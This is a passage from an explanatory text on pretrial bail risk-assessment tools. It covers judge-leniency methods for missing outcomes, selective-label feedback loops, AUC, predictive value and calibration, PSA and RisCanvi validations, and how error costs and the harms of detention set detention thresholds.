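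### Using the difference between lenient and strict judges

Many courts assign cases by rota, so which judge a defendant gets is close to random. Over many cases, a strict judge and a lenient judge on the same rota should therefore see a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that the data don't record. Some judges release far more people than others, so some of the defendants a strict judge detains have counterparts whom a lenient judge released, and whose behaviour after release is on record.

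Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in a method called contraction, which compares a model with judges. In this invented example, two judges each see 100 defendants.

| | Released | Failed to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 12 |
| The 10 of those 90 whom the model rates riskiest | 10 | 5 |
| Left after detaining those 10 | 80 | 7 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 10 |

The model ranks the 90 people whom the lenient judge released by predicted risk, and the researcher removes the ten with the highest risk. Five of these ten had failed, so 80 people remain, with seven failures. The strict judge also released 80 people out of a similar hundred, and ten of them failed. At the same release rate, using the model to choose the extra detentions therefore gives three fewer failures. Every outcome in the comparison was observed, so nobody has to guess what a detained person would have done. Kleinberg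 and colleagues used this approach on their New York cases.

With numbers this small, the difference between seven and ten could easily be luck, and a real comparison needs thousands of cases. The lenient judge had also detained ten people before the model ranked anyone. If that judge is good at spotting danger that the data don't show, the judge accounts for some of the success, and a model used alone might do worse. The method can also test only policies that detain more people than the lenient judge did.

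Random assignment also lets us compare the two judges' needless detentions, even though nobody can identify a single one. Let *T* be the number of people in each hundred who would fail if released. *T* is about the same for both judges because their caseloads are alike.

- The lenient judge released 12 of the *T*, so *T* − 12 of them were among the ten people detained. The needless detentions number 10 − (*T* − 12) = 22 − *T*.
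- The strict judge released ten of the *T*, so *T* − 10 of them were among the 20 detained. The needless detentions number 20 − (*T* − 10) = 30 − *T*.

The strict judge detained ten more people than the lenient one and prevented two more failures, and so made eight more needless detentions, whatever *T* is.

D'Amour explains how Ben-Michael and colleagues apply the same cancellation to randomized trials in which judges see a tool's advice in some cases but not others. Such a trial can measure exactly how much the advice changes the judges' errors, provided that people's behaviour after release doesn't depend on whether a tool was involved. For a tool that decided alone, the trial can only set upper and lower limits, because some people whom the tool would release are still in jail. But pooling the two halves of the trial gives tighter limits than a comparison with the most lenient group of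 decisions alone.

### Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone

A judge who released every defendant would see every outcome, and that judge's failure rate would be the base rate. No such judge exists, but a court may have several who come close. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, used them to estimate the missing figure in a large mid-Atlantic city, with 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Different judges work different shifts there, so the researchers first adjusted for the shift and date. Then they

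1. plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of pretrial misconduct among the people that judge released;
2. drew the best-fitting straight line through the 62 points;
3. extended the line to a release rate of 100% and read off the misconduct rate there;
4. repeated this using only defendants with risk scores at or below a given cutoff, for a series of cutoffs.

In the third step, the researchers estimated the base rate for all defendants. In the fourth, they estimated how much misconduct would follow if the court obeyed the tool and released exactly the people at or below each cutoff. They could then compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate.

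Judges in this city released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. Based on these two figures alone, the base rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 30%. The straight-line estimate was 14.7%, with a standard error of one point, so the true figure is probably within about two points of that. Giving more weight to the most lenient judges lowered the estimate to 13.5%.

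The estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% for everyone is lower than the 15.9% observed among released people, which implies a rate of only about 9% for the 17% in jail. But this implied rate is very uncertain, because an error of one point in the estimate for everyone becomes an error of about six points for the detained group. Any rate from zero to about 20% would be consistent with the estimate, so the detained group may well have been somewhat riskier than the released group.

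Still, extrapolation narrows the range of possible results a great deal. When Angelova and colleagues assumed the best and then the worst outcome for every detained person, the share of judges who did worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. With extrapolation, they could conclude that most judges did worse, a finding examined in a later section.

The method's weak point is its assumption that the line stays straight beyond the most lenient judge. In this city the most lenient judges released over 95% of defendants, so the line has to be extended only a short way. As a check, Angelova and colleagues stopped the line at the most lenient judge at each cutoff and assumed the best and worst outcomes for the remaining defendants. Their conclusion held. In a court where even the most lenient judge releases only 60%, the researcher would be guessing about the other 40%.

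An exact answer is possible only under certain conditions. In the example with two judges, the lenient one released ten more people and had two more failures, so the extra people failed at a rate of 20%. Chen and colleagues work out when a ratio of this kind equals the base rate of failure for everyone with the same record. Roughly, the people over whom judges disagree must be as risky, on average, as all the others with that record. Judges with any skill will violate this condition, since they will tend to agree about the clearly safe and the clearly dangerous and to disagree about the people in between. Chen and colleagues call such conditions "overly strong". When the conditions fail, their method uses a range of possible risks and trains a model to do as well as it can across that range.

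Researchers can use judge assignment to improve a model as well as to test one. *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used it to correct algorithms for unseen outcomes in New York City, and the corrected algorithms made more accurate predictions.

### People whom every judge detains

Comparing judges helps only where they disagree. If every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, none of them is released, and even an extrapolation to a 100% release rate has no direct evidence about that group. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes this objection to the standard corrections and gives the example of offenders who are ineligible for bail. Reweighting fails for them too, because no similar defendants were released who could be given extra weight.

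The paper proposes using agreement among decision-makers to label these cases. If they would consistently refuse someone, the developer assigns the label that the refusal implies, which in a bail case is failure. This is milder than counting every detention as a failure, because it leaves out cases on which judges disagree. It is reasonable if the judges agree because they know something relevant. But they might also agree because they share a prejudice or because a statute gives them no choice, and then the label is a guess treated as an observed outcome. Where the reason for the agreement is unclear, the paper suggests using the method only to evaluate a model.

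Where the law requires detention, a court has no decision to make and doesn't need a prediction. Defendants whom judges could release but never do are a harder problem. If they make up 5% of all defendants, the base rate remains uncertain by five percentage points, and better analysis of the other defendants can't reduce that uncertainty. A developer can at least report the size of this group and decline to score its members.

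### When detentions shape the next model

So far, the missing outcomes have come from judges' decisions. Once a court follows a model, the model also affects whose outcomes are missing, and the data for the next model will have those gaps.

Suppose that 15% of a certain group would fail to appear if released, but the first model estimates their risk at 30%, and the court detains everyone above 25%. The whole group is detained, so next year's data contain no outcomes for them. If the developer drops detained cases, the new model has no data to correct the 30% estimate. If the developer counts detention as failure, the group's recorded failure rate rises to 100%. If the developer keeps the recorded label, which shows no missed court date, the rate falls to 0%. The next model then recommends releasing the whole group, and the court can observe the true rate of 15%.

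Later data tend to correct an underestimate of risk. If the first model had put the group's risk at 5%, the court would have released the group, and the next dataset would have shown the true 15%. Errors that keep people in jail are likely to last longer, unless someone deliberately tests them.

Researchers have proved that this can happen in principle. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows that labels collected under a fixed threshold may not be enough to improve on the imperfect model that set it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as is mathematically possible, even if people's behaviour never changes. In the proof, everyone in the population would have a good outcome if accepted,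 but the model accepts only the 10% with a certain trait. All of them do well, and after retraining the model treats the trait as a very strong sign of success, because it has no data showing that the other 90% would have done just as well.

One remedy is to keep the refused cases, give each a range of possible risks, and train the model against the worst case within that range. In a simulation of lending, a model trained this way performed nearly as well as one trained with every outcome known. The method depends on each range containing the true risk.

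Kilbertus and colleagues propose making decisions partly at random, so that no kind of person is always refused and the data keep coming. A bank that did this would make some bad loans. In a bail court it would mean jailing some people by lottery, which would be very hard to defend, although a court might accept a lottery that only released people who would otherwise stay in custody. Court decisions already have some accidental randomness because judges differ. If a tool led all the judges to decide alike, the court would be more consistent, but researchers would lose the differences they need to check the tool.

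Evidence from real courts is harder to interpret. Steging and Zbiegień write that such loops have been shown to perpetuate harmful bias in predictions of reoffending. But they cite a 2016 rejoinder by Flores and colleagues to accusations that COMPAS was biased, which is weak support for the claim.

The mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied met some of the conditions for a feedback loop. The tool's developers tested it on released defendants and updated it several times to reflect more recent ones. But judges released more than half of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, so the court kept recording outcomes for people with high scores. A feedback loop is more dangerous where judges nearly always follow the tool.

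## Measuring how accurate and how reliable the predictions are

After released defendants' cases end, a court can compare a tool's scores with what those defendants did. This check leaves out the people who stayed in jail. Even for released people, the same tool can look excellent or nearly useless depending on which measure its developer reports.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

Plain accuracy is the share of predictions that turn out to be right. Suppose police would arrest 300 of 10,000 defendants (3%) for a violent crime if the court released everyone. A tool flags half of those 300 and 15% of the other 9,700.

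| | Violent arrest if released | No violent arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 150 | 1,455 | 1,605 |
| **Not flagged** | 150 | 8,245 | 8,395 |
| **Total** | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The tool is correct for 150 of the flagged people and 8,245 of the others, so its accuracy is 84%. A tool that never flagged anyone would be correct for 9,700 people, an accuracy of 97%, but a judge could not use it to distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk ones.

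RisCanvi is a risk score that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) tested it on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019, 29% of whom went back on a new sentence within five years. RisCanvi was 71.5% accurate, compared with 64.6% for a simple points score that the researchers built. But RisCanvi rated almost everyone as safe, so it missed 84% of the people who went back and wrongly flagged 5% of those who stayed out. The points score missed 17% and wrongly flagged 43%. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it doesn't show this difference.

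### How often a flag is right

A judge deciding on a flagged defendant needs to know what share of people with that flag go on to have the predicted outcome. This share is the flag's positive predictive value. In the example it is 150 ÷ 1,605, or about 9%, so about 91% of the flagged people would have no violent arrest.

The flag still carries some information. Only 1.8% of the unflagged people (150 of 8,395) would have a violent arrest, so a flagged person's risk is about five times as high. In a reply to critics who think violence before trial is too rare to predict, Desmarais and co-authors cite studies in which pretrial tools predicted it much better than chance. The tool in this example also does much better than chance, but most of the people it flags would not have a violent arrest.

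The reason is that the tool's 15% error rate applies to 9,700 people, while its 50% success rate applies to only 300. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, works out how good a tool would need to be to overcome this. The likelihood ratio is the share of true cases that a tool flags, divided by the share of everyone else that it flags. Here it is 50% ÷ 15%, or about 3.3. A flag multiplies the odds by this ratio:

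odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio = (3 ÷ 97) × 3.3 ≈ 10 ÷ 97

Among the people flagged, ten have a violent arrest for every 97 who don't, so about 9% of flags are correct. For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 32. A tool that still flagged 150 of the 300 people with a violent arrest could then wrongly flag only about 150 of the other 9,700, instead of 1,455.

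Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios between 2 and 6. The evidence is fairly thin, consisting of one direct calculation (4.3 for COMPAS in a Florida county) and inferences from other published figures. Even a tool well above this range could have the same problem. If it caught 80% of the 300 and wrongly flagged only 10% of the rest, it would flag 1,210 people, of whom 240, or about one in five, would be flagged correctly.

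Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help, because the same people still rank highest. A stricter threshold can make each flag more likely to be correct, but the tool then identifies fewer of the 300.

The 3% base rate comes from released people, and one objection is that those in jail may be more dangerous. Pollanen replies that even if the true base rate were 6%, a flag would need a likelihood ratio of about 16 to be correct half the time. The problem is much milder for common outcomes. If 30% of defendants would have a new arrest of any kind, a tool with a likelihood ratio of 3.3 would be correct for about 59% of the people it flagged.

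### What AUC measures

Most validation studies report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who failed than to a randomly chosen person who didn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

For the tool in the example, which only flags people or doesn't, the calculation is short:

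- The tool flags the person who failed and not the other in 50% × 85% = 42.5% of pairs.
- It treats the two alike in 50% of pairs, either flagging both or flagging neither. Half of that is 25%.
- The AUC is 42.5% + 25% = 67.5%, or 0.675.

An AUC of 0.675 is normal for a pretrial tool, as the studies below show, yet 91% of the people this tool flags are false positives. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the base rate. It would still be 0.675 if the base rate were 30% instead of 3%.

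The AUC is useful for comparing how well two tools rank people because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What is Validation?* calls this ranking ability "discrimination", a statistical term unrelated to prejudice. To understand what a flag means for a particular defendant, a court also needs the predictive value.

### Calibration

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a tool with accurate percentages doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same but its percentages would all be wrong. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Researchers check it by grouping people by predicted risk and seeing whether, for example, about 10% of those scored at 10% failed.

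A well-calibrated tool can still fail to distinguish higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. A tool that gave all 10,000 defendants a 3% risk would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUC of 0.5. A calibrated version of the tool in the example would give flagged people a risk of 9% and everyone else 2%, which is more informative than the label "high risk".

The PSA gives scores from 1 to 6, not percentages. A court can use past cases to attach a percentage to each score, as Fresno County did. The PSA is then well calibrated if those percentages still hold for the people now coming to court.

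### The validation record

Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments*, reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, and judged their validity to be typically "good to excellent". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that, given one person who failed on release and one who didn't, the tools rated the person who failed as higher risk about two times in three.

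The adjectives need care because researchers use different scales. Three recent PSA validations show this:

- Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, call an AUC of 0.60 "fair" and 0.65 "good".
- Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, a study of New Mexico, call the same values "poor" and "fair".
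- Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Evidence to Move Forward*, a study of Multnomah County in Oregon, call them "weak" and "moderate" evidence.

A court should therefore ask for the number. It should also ask about calibration, which very few validation studies report, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. The three recent studies at least give the outcome rate for each score, so a court can build its own table of risks.

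Each of the three studies used only about a fifth of the available cases. In Multnomah County this was largely by design, because the researchers took closed cases and counted each person once. In New Mexico, jail release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the other logs were handwritten or badly scanned, so out of 53,268 cases Severson and colleagues kept 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts. They say they excluded people who stayed in custody, but their table lists only 83% of the sample as released. If the other 17% were in jail, their clean records provide little evidence of how accurate the score is.

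The New Mexico results for violence are close to the invented example. Of the 1,388 defendants with a violence flag, 12.7% had new violent activity, compared with 4.7% of the 9,484 without one. The AUC was 0.584, and the likelihood ratio works out to about 2.4, near the bottom of Pollanen's range. About seven in ten of the defendants with new violent activity had no flag. In Multnomah County, officials left the violence flag off the report that judges receive because other places had found it unreliable.

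### Does machine learning predict better than a simple score?

Opaque models seem to have little or no accuracy advantage over simple ones on ordinary court records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence as mixed. *From Arraignment to Resolution* summarises research from 2023 in which simple models, some short enough to fit on one page, matched the accuracy of opaque ones on pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data using only a person's age and number of prior crimes reached an AUC of 0.72 for rearrest within two years.

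Singh and Castillo directly compared boosted trees with a simple points score in Catalonia, using balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of reoffenders that a model flags and the share of other people that it clears, so a model can't do well by labelling everyone safe. The boosted trees reached 70.7% and the points score 70.0%.

Machine learning sometimes does beat a simpler method. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) used a random forest to identify the 100 people most likely to return to jail within a year, so that a mental health team could offer them help. The model did 12% better than picking the people with the most jail bookings in the previous year. That is a real gain, but a single count of past bookings is a weak baseline, and a bail court would want a comparison with a tool like the PSA.

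Chouldechova and Lum (2020), in *The Present and Future of AI in Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Instruments*, think that missed hearings and arrests depend so heavily on chance that no method can make much more accurate predictions from the usual data. Using many more inputs may not help. They cite an investigation of COMPAS, which considers over 100 factors, that found age alone accounted for more than half of its risk score. A vendor offering a complex model should have to show that it predicts better than a short points score on the court's own recent cases, and by enough to justify using a calculation that a defendant can't check.

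### Whether the same file always gets the same score

None of these measures tests whether the scores were calculated correctly. The PSA depends on staff reading criminal records, and two people can read the same record differently. The 21-year-old in the first section, who was accused of shoplifting, missed one hearing last year. If a clerk overlooks it, his failure-to-appear score falls from 4 to 3 and his new-arrest score from 5 to 4. Software can't detect the missing entry, although it does prevent mistakes in the addition.

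PSA results also depend on local definitions. In Multnomah County, a group of judges, lawyers, victims' advocates and community representatives wrote its own list of violent offences for the tool. The same record could therefore produce a violence flag in one county but not in another.

To test this kind of reliability, a court can have two staff members separately score the same set of old files and count how often they agree. Chicago Policy Review's *Risk Assessment Instruments as a Part of Bail Reform* relays researchers' advice to run such tests regularly, and Zottola and colleagues recommend a twice-yearly review of how staff score cases. None of the three recent validations reports a rate of agreement. Lovins and Magnuson define reliability as consistent scoring by different assessors, but their analysis covers only outcome rates and AUCs. Without such a test, a court cannot tell whether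 a weak AUC comes from factors that predict poorly or from staff entering them incorrectly.

### Whether the score works in another county

The PSA failure-to-appear score performed differently in the three validations. The table gives the share of people with each score who missed a hearing.

| Score | New Mexico, two districts | Multnomah County | Pennington County |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 14.5% | 32.9% |
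| 2 | 16.8% | 25.5% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 27.2% | 27.8% | 35.8% |
| 4 | 36.7% | 35.3% | 36.3% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 43.6% | 42.7% |
| 6 | 51.5% | 43.2% | 41.4% |
| **AUC** | **0.713** | **0.633** | **0.55** |

In New Mexico, people with the worst failure-to-appear score missed court five times as often as people with the best. In Pennington County, the two groups missed court at nearly the same rate, and people with a score of 1 missed court more often than New Mexicans with a score of 3. The new-arrest score predicted better there, with an AUC of 0.63. Zottola and colleagues advise the county not to use the failure-to-appear score to set release conditions.

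Much of the failure came from predictions for Native American defendants, who made up 63% of the cases. The AUC for this group was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.64 for white defendants. The county's records may also have contributed, because its computer system could store only one outcome per case. A defendant who was arrested and then missed a hearing would count as having attended, which could hide missed hearings among people with long records and high scores. The published figures also conflict. If 37.2% missed court, 37.1% had a new arrest and nobody could be in both groups, only about 26% had neither, but the report gives that share as about two-thirds.

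A score can still rank defendants by risk in a new place even when the percentages attached to it are wrong there. The failure-to-appear score had almost the same AUC in New Mexico's two districts (0.704 and 0.700), but 65% of defendants attended court in one district and 79% in the other. Part of the gap may reflect differences in defendants' records, but a court that borrows a score should still collect its own outcome rates before telling judges what a score of 3 means. HRDAG notes that jurisdictions rarely validate tools locally.

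### Whether the score still works in later years

After a successful reform, a tool that was once accurate can make outdated overestimates of risk, the "zombie predictions" described earlier. Chouldechova and Lum give the same warning, citing Koepke and Robinson's *Danger Ahead* (2018).

Suppose 40% of people with a certain record used to miss court, and text-message reminders cut missed hearings by a quarter for everyone. Their true risk is now 30%, but the old model still predicts 40%. A court that detains people above 35% would jail the whole group, even though their true risk is below that threshold. The AUC would change little, since the reminders have left people in nearly the same order of risk. To detect the problem, the court has to compare the predicted rates with new outcomes. If the reminders help forgetful people more than people who are avoiding court, the order will change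 too, and the model may need retraining.

Researchers have tested the PSA twice in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque. Severson and colleagues report that the first study covered 10,289 felony cases from 2017 to 2020 and found AUCs of 0.64 for both failure to appear and new crime, and 0.57 for the violence flag. The University of New Mexico's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* added data up to June 2023. The AUCs were stable, ranging from 0.58 to 0.69, so the PSA ranked defendants by risk about as well when the data included the pandemic years.

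The rates of failure had changed, though, and some of the PSA's factors contributed very little. Age had almost no correlation with new crime or violence in Bernalillo County, although it was among the most important factors in the two other New Mexico districts. So an overall score can be stable even when some of its factors no longer work locally.

If only the outcome rates have changed, a court can keep the tool's point system and update the percentages attached to each score. New York City's pretrial agency updated the reappearance rates for its eight-factor release score in March 2026, according to CJA's *Updating the Data* (2026).

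### Whether an equally accurate model would agree

Chouldechova and Lum point out that many different models usually predict pretrial failure about equally well. These models may still disagree about individuals. Two models that are each wrong about 20 of the same 100 defendants agree on everyone if they make the same errors, but disagree on 40 people if they have no errors in common. Someone among those 40 could go to jail because a developer happened to pick one model over another that was equally accurate.

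In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo built 78 points scores that were almost equally accurate but weighted the factors quite differently. Two scores picked at random gave the same result for a given person 91% of the time. But for about 30% of people, at least one of the 78 gave a different result from the rest. Most of these people were close to the threshold.

Models might disagree more than this in bail cases. The study covered sentenced prisoners, and its models had to meet extra conditions, such as never lowering someone's score for a worse record. These conditions may have made the models more alike. Earlier researchers found more disagreement on the COMPAS data. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work in which the instability disproportionately affected minority groups.

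A court can test whether a defendant's rating depends on the choice of model without building a huge number of models. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports experiments in which a small, varied set of models gave nearly the same estimate of disagreement as a set of about two million. The court could then tell the judge when a defendant's rating depends on that choice.

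Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the principle that doubt should favour the accused. In their test, this wrongly flagged 28% of the people who stayed out of prison, compared with 43% for a single points score, but it missed 31% of those who went back, compared with 17% for the points score. The rule may have had an unusual advantage in this study because, for people released between 2015 and 2018, the training data included only those already known to have reoffended. This would push the models towards overestimating risk, and choosing the lowest score would partly correct that.

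## Setting the threshold: what each kind of error costs

In Catalonia, giving each person the lowest of 78 scores wrongly flagged fewer people but missed more of those who went back to prison. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad one kind of error is compared with the other. A court that detains people above some level of risk has made that judgment, even if it never stated one, because every threshold implies a ratio between the harms of the two errors.

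### Turning costs into a threshold

Suppose a false positive costs *A* and a false negative costs *B*, in whatever unit the court likes, and correct decisions cost nothing. A defendant would commit pretrial misconduct with probability *p* if released. If the court detains this person, the chance of a false positive is 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*A*. If the court releases the person, the expected cost is *pB*. Detention is the cheaper choice when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*A*, which rearranges to

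*p* > *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*)

If a false negative is ten times as bad as a false positive (*B* = 10*A*), the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If a false positive is ten times as bad (*A* = 10*B*), it is 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, give a general version of this rule and point out that machine-learning research mostly assumes both errors are equally bad. A developer who keeps a 50% cutoff is therefore making the same assumption, perhaps without noticing that it is a moral choice.

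The harm from each kind of error can also differ from case to case, and Babii and colleagues let the threshold vary with the facts. It should certainly vary with the outcome being predicted. A missed hearing may waste a morning of the court's time, while a stabbing can kill someone. A single threshold for "pretrial misconduct" treats the two as equally harmful.

Another way to use the costs is to build them into the training. If *B* = 10*A*, the developer counts each past failure ten times. This can lead to the right decisions, but the model's output is no longer a probability. Someone with a true risk of 9% would score about 50%, and a judge who read that score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk. The court also couldn't change the ratio without retraining the model. It seems better to predict first and set the threshold separately. Kilbertus and colleagues cite research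 that recommends this separation, though they warn that it can fail when the court's decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

### Detaining the right person also has a cost

The formula so far treats a correct detention as free. But someone who really would have committed an offence still spends weeks in a cell and may lose a job. Let *L* be the cost of detention whether or not the prediction was right, and let *H* be the harm that the person would do if they committed the offence. Detention always costs *L* and averts *H* with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile when *pH* is larger than *L*, or

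*p* > *L* ÷ *H*

The two rules give the same threshold when *A* and *B* count both the harm each error causes and the harm it avoids. A needless detention causes *L* and avoids no harm, so *A* = *L*. Releasing someone who then commits the offence causes *H* but avoids the *L* that detention would have caused, so *B* = *H* − *L*. Then *A* + *B* = *H*, and *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*) equals *L* ÷ *H*.

It is easy to forget to subtract *L* and set *B* = *H*, which always makes the threshold too low. If the offence is three times as harmful as the detention, the correct threshold is one in three, and the mistaken one is one in four. If the offence is less harmful than the detention, *L* ÷ *H* is above 100%, so the court should release the person even if the offence is certain. Under the mistaken formula, the court would still detain the person if the risk were high enough.

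Stevenson and Mayson argue in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022) that American constitutional law already implies the second rule. The law permits detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty, so detention must at least avert more harm than it inflicts. Because the law forbids punishment before trial, the court can't discount the detained person's suffering as deserved.

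The tool in the last section flagged 1,605 people, of whom 150 would have had a violent arrest if released. Detaining them all would take about 10.7 detentions to prevent each arrest, which is worthwhile only if the harm behind one violent arrest is at least 10.7 times the harm of one detention. Under the other rule, the 1,455 false positives come to 9.7 for each arrest prevented, so *B* has to be at least 9.7 times *A*. The two results are equivalent, because the difference of 1 is the harm of detaining the person who would have been arrested.

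A group's average risk can hide members whom the court should plainly release. Suppose 800 of the 1,605 people flagged have a risk of 14%, and the other 805 have a risk of 4.7%. The court would have to detain about seven people from the riskier half to prevent one arrest, and about 21 from the other half. If it accepts at most ten detentions per arrest prevented, it should release the less risky half, although the group as a whole is close to that limit. To identify that half, the court needs calibrated percentages for narrower groups than "flagged" and "not flagged".

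### What detention does to people

Where courts assign judges more or less at random, researchers can measure part of *L* by comparing defendants who were assigned strict judges with those who were assigned lenient ones. This is the same difference between judges that was used earlier to fill in missing outcomes. Comparing detained people directly with released people wouldn't isolate the effect of detention, because judges detain those who already look likely to be convicted or to offend.

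In an invented example, a strict judge and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge detains 400, and courts later convict 564 of the 1,000. The lenient judge detains 300, and courts convict 550. The 100 extra detentions lead to 14 extra convictions, so detention raises the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points for defendants the two judges would treat differently. This estimate is valid only if the bail judge affects the verdict through detention alone, which is more plausible when someone else runs the trial. It also requires that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would.

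*The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) applied this design to more than 400,000 defendants in Philadelphia and Miami and linked court files to tax records. The estimates below come from *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021), a review of this research.

| Outcome | Effect of detention, in percentage points |
|---|---|
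| Found guilty | +14.0 |
| Missed a court hearing | −15.6 |
| New arrest before the case ended | −18.9 |
| New arrest after the case ended | +12.1 |
| Formal job three to four years after the bail hearing | −9.4 |

Most of the extra convictions were guilty pleas. *Guilty until proven innocent* (American Economic Association, 2018) reports that release lowered the chance of a guilty plea by 10.8 percentage points. A likely reason is that someone in jail can often plead guilty for a sentence of time already served and go home that day. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) notes that this gives innocent people a reason to plead guilty, especially to minor charges, where waiting for a trial can be worse than the sentence.

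Other studies also find that pretrial detention increases convictions, though by varying amounts. Stevenson's *Distortion of Justice* (2018) studied cases before Philadelphia magistrates, who have no role in a case after the bail hearing. It estimated a rise of 6.2 percentage points from an average conviction rate of 49%, a relative increase of about 13%. In a later study of New York City, Koppel and colleagues (2022) misreport this as 13 percentage points, about twice the original estimate, so these figures are worth checking against the original papers. They also cite Leslie and Pope's estimate of 14 points for people facing felony charges in New York.

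The effects on crime matter most for the threshold. Detention prevented new arrests while people were in jail but led to more arrests afterwards, possibly because people had lost their jobs. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang conclude that detention had no net effect on future crime. Dobbie and Yang report that Leslie and Pope found that the later increase partly offset the earlier reduction in New York felony cases.

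If detention raises the chance of a later offence by *q*, and that offence is as harmful as the one prevented, detention prevents an expected harm of *pH* but causes *qH* as well as *L*. The threshold then becomes (*L* ÷ *H*) + *q*. With *L* ÷ *H* at 10% and *q* at 12 points, it rises from 10% to 22%. The 12 points are for arrests of any kind, so the figure for violence could be quite different, but a court that sets *q* to zero assumes that detention has no effect on anyone's behaviour after release.

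In *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021), Dobbie and Yang estimate that a person detained for just three days loses about $29,000 in earnings and benefits over a working life, though they warn that the estimate is very noisy. Detained people in the two cities studied had an average formal income of only $4,524 a year. Dobbie and Yang also find that poverty increased more in counties where detention rose more, but this is only a correlation, and counties differ in many other ways.

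The 2018 study estimated the net social cost of one detention at between $55,143 and $99,124. This includes jail costs, the cost of catching people who miss court, later crime and lost earnings. It leaves out the value of freedom and of caring for one's family, as well as any deterrent effect on people who were never arrested.

All of these estimates describe defendants about whom judges disagree. These defendants made up only about 13% of the Philadelphia and Miami sample and were more likely than others to face misdemeanor or nonviolent charges. The results are good evidence for releasing more people of that kind, but they don't show what would happen if a court released a man whom every judge would detain for attempted murder.

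### People remanded and then not imprisoned

In England and Wales, many people spend time in custody before a court acquits them or gives them a sentence that involves no prison. Ellis (2026), in *Bromley Briefings Prison Factfile*, gives the figures for 2024:

| Remanded by | Later acquitted | Later given a non-custodial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Magistrates' courts | 9% | 11% |
| Crown Court | 14% | 16% |

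The next year was similar. *Criminal Justice Statistics, December 2025* reports that 71% of those remanded at the Crown Court, which hears the more serious cases, received immediate prison sentences. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Justice Statistics quarterly* (2026) puts the share at 79% including suspended prison sentences, which send people to prison only if they break the terms.

The proportion is much higher for children. In the year to March 2025, 62% of children remanded to custody did not receive a custodial sentence, according to Transform Justice's *Custodial remand of children* (2026). That includes 15% whom the court acquitted or whose cases collapsed.

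These figures show how often the state takes away more liberty before trial than it can justify afterwards. They don't show how many of these people were false positives, because someone innocent of the original charge might still have fled if released, and someone later sent to prison might have attended every hearing. The figures matter for *L* because courts usually credit time on remand against a prison sentence. Someone who later gets two years may therefore lose little extra liberty by being detained before trial, while someone who is acquitted never gets those months back.

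HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *‘Everything is after sentencing’* (2026) reports 1.8 self-inflicted deaths per 1,000 remand prisoners, compared with 0.8 per 1,000 sentenced prisoners. Part of the gap may come from who is on remand, since 67% of those surveyed said they had mental health difficulties. The inspectors also describe people who leave prison after a not-guilty verdict to find they have lost their job or home. In September 2022, about 770 people had been on remand for more than two years, according to Ellis, and the government has since said it is too costly to keep providing this figure.

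### How people weigh jail against crime

Lost wages and conviction rates don't capture what it is like to be locked up. Stevenson and Mayson tried to measure this directly, without converting everything into dollars. They asked people to imagine themselves both in jail and as the victim of a crime, with questions such as how much time in jail would be as bad as a burglary. The median answers were:

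- one day in jail is as bad as a burglary;
- three days are as bad as a robbery;
- a month is as bad as an aggravated assault.

The answers barely varied with race, gender or class, and people who had been in jail or had been victims of crime gave similar answers.

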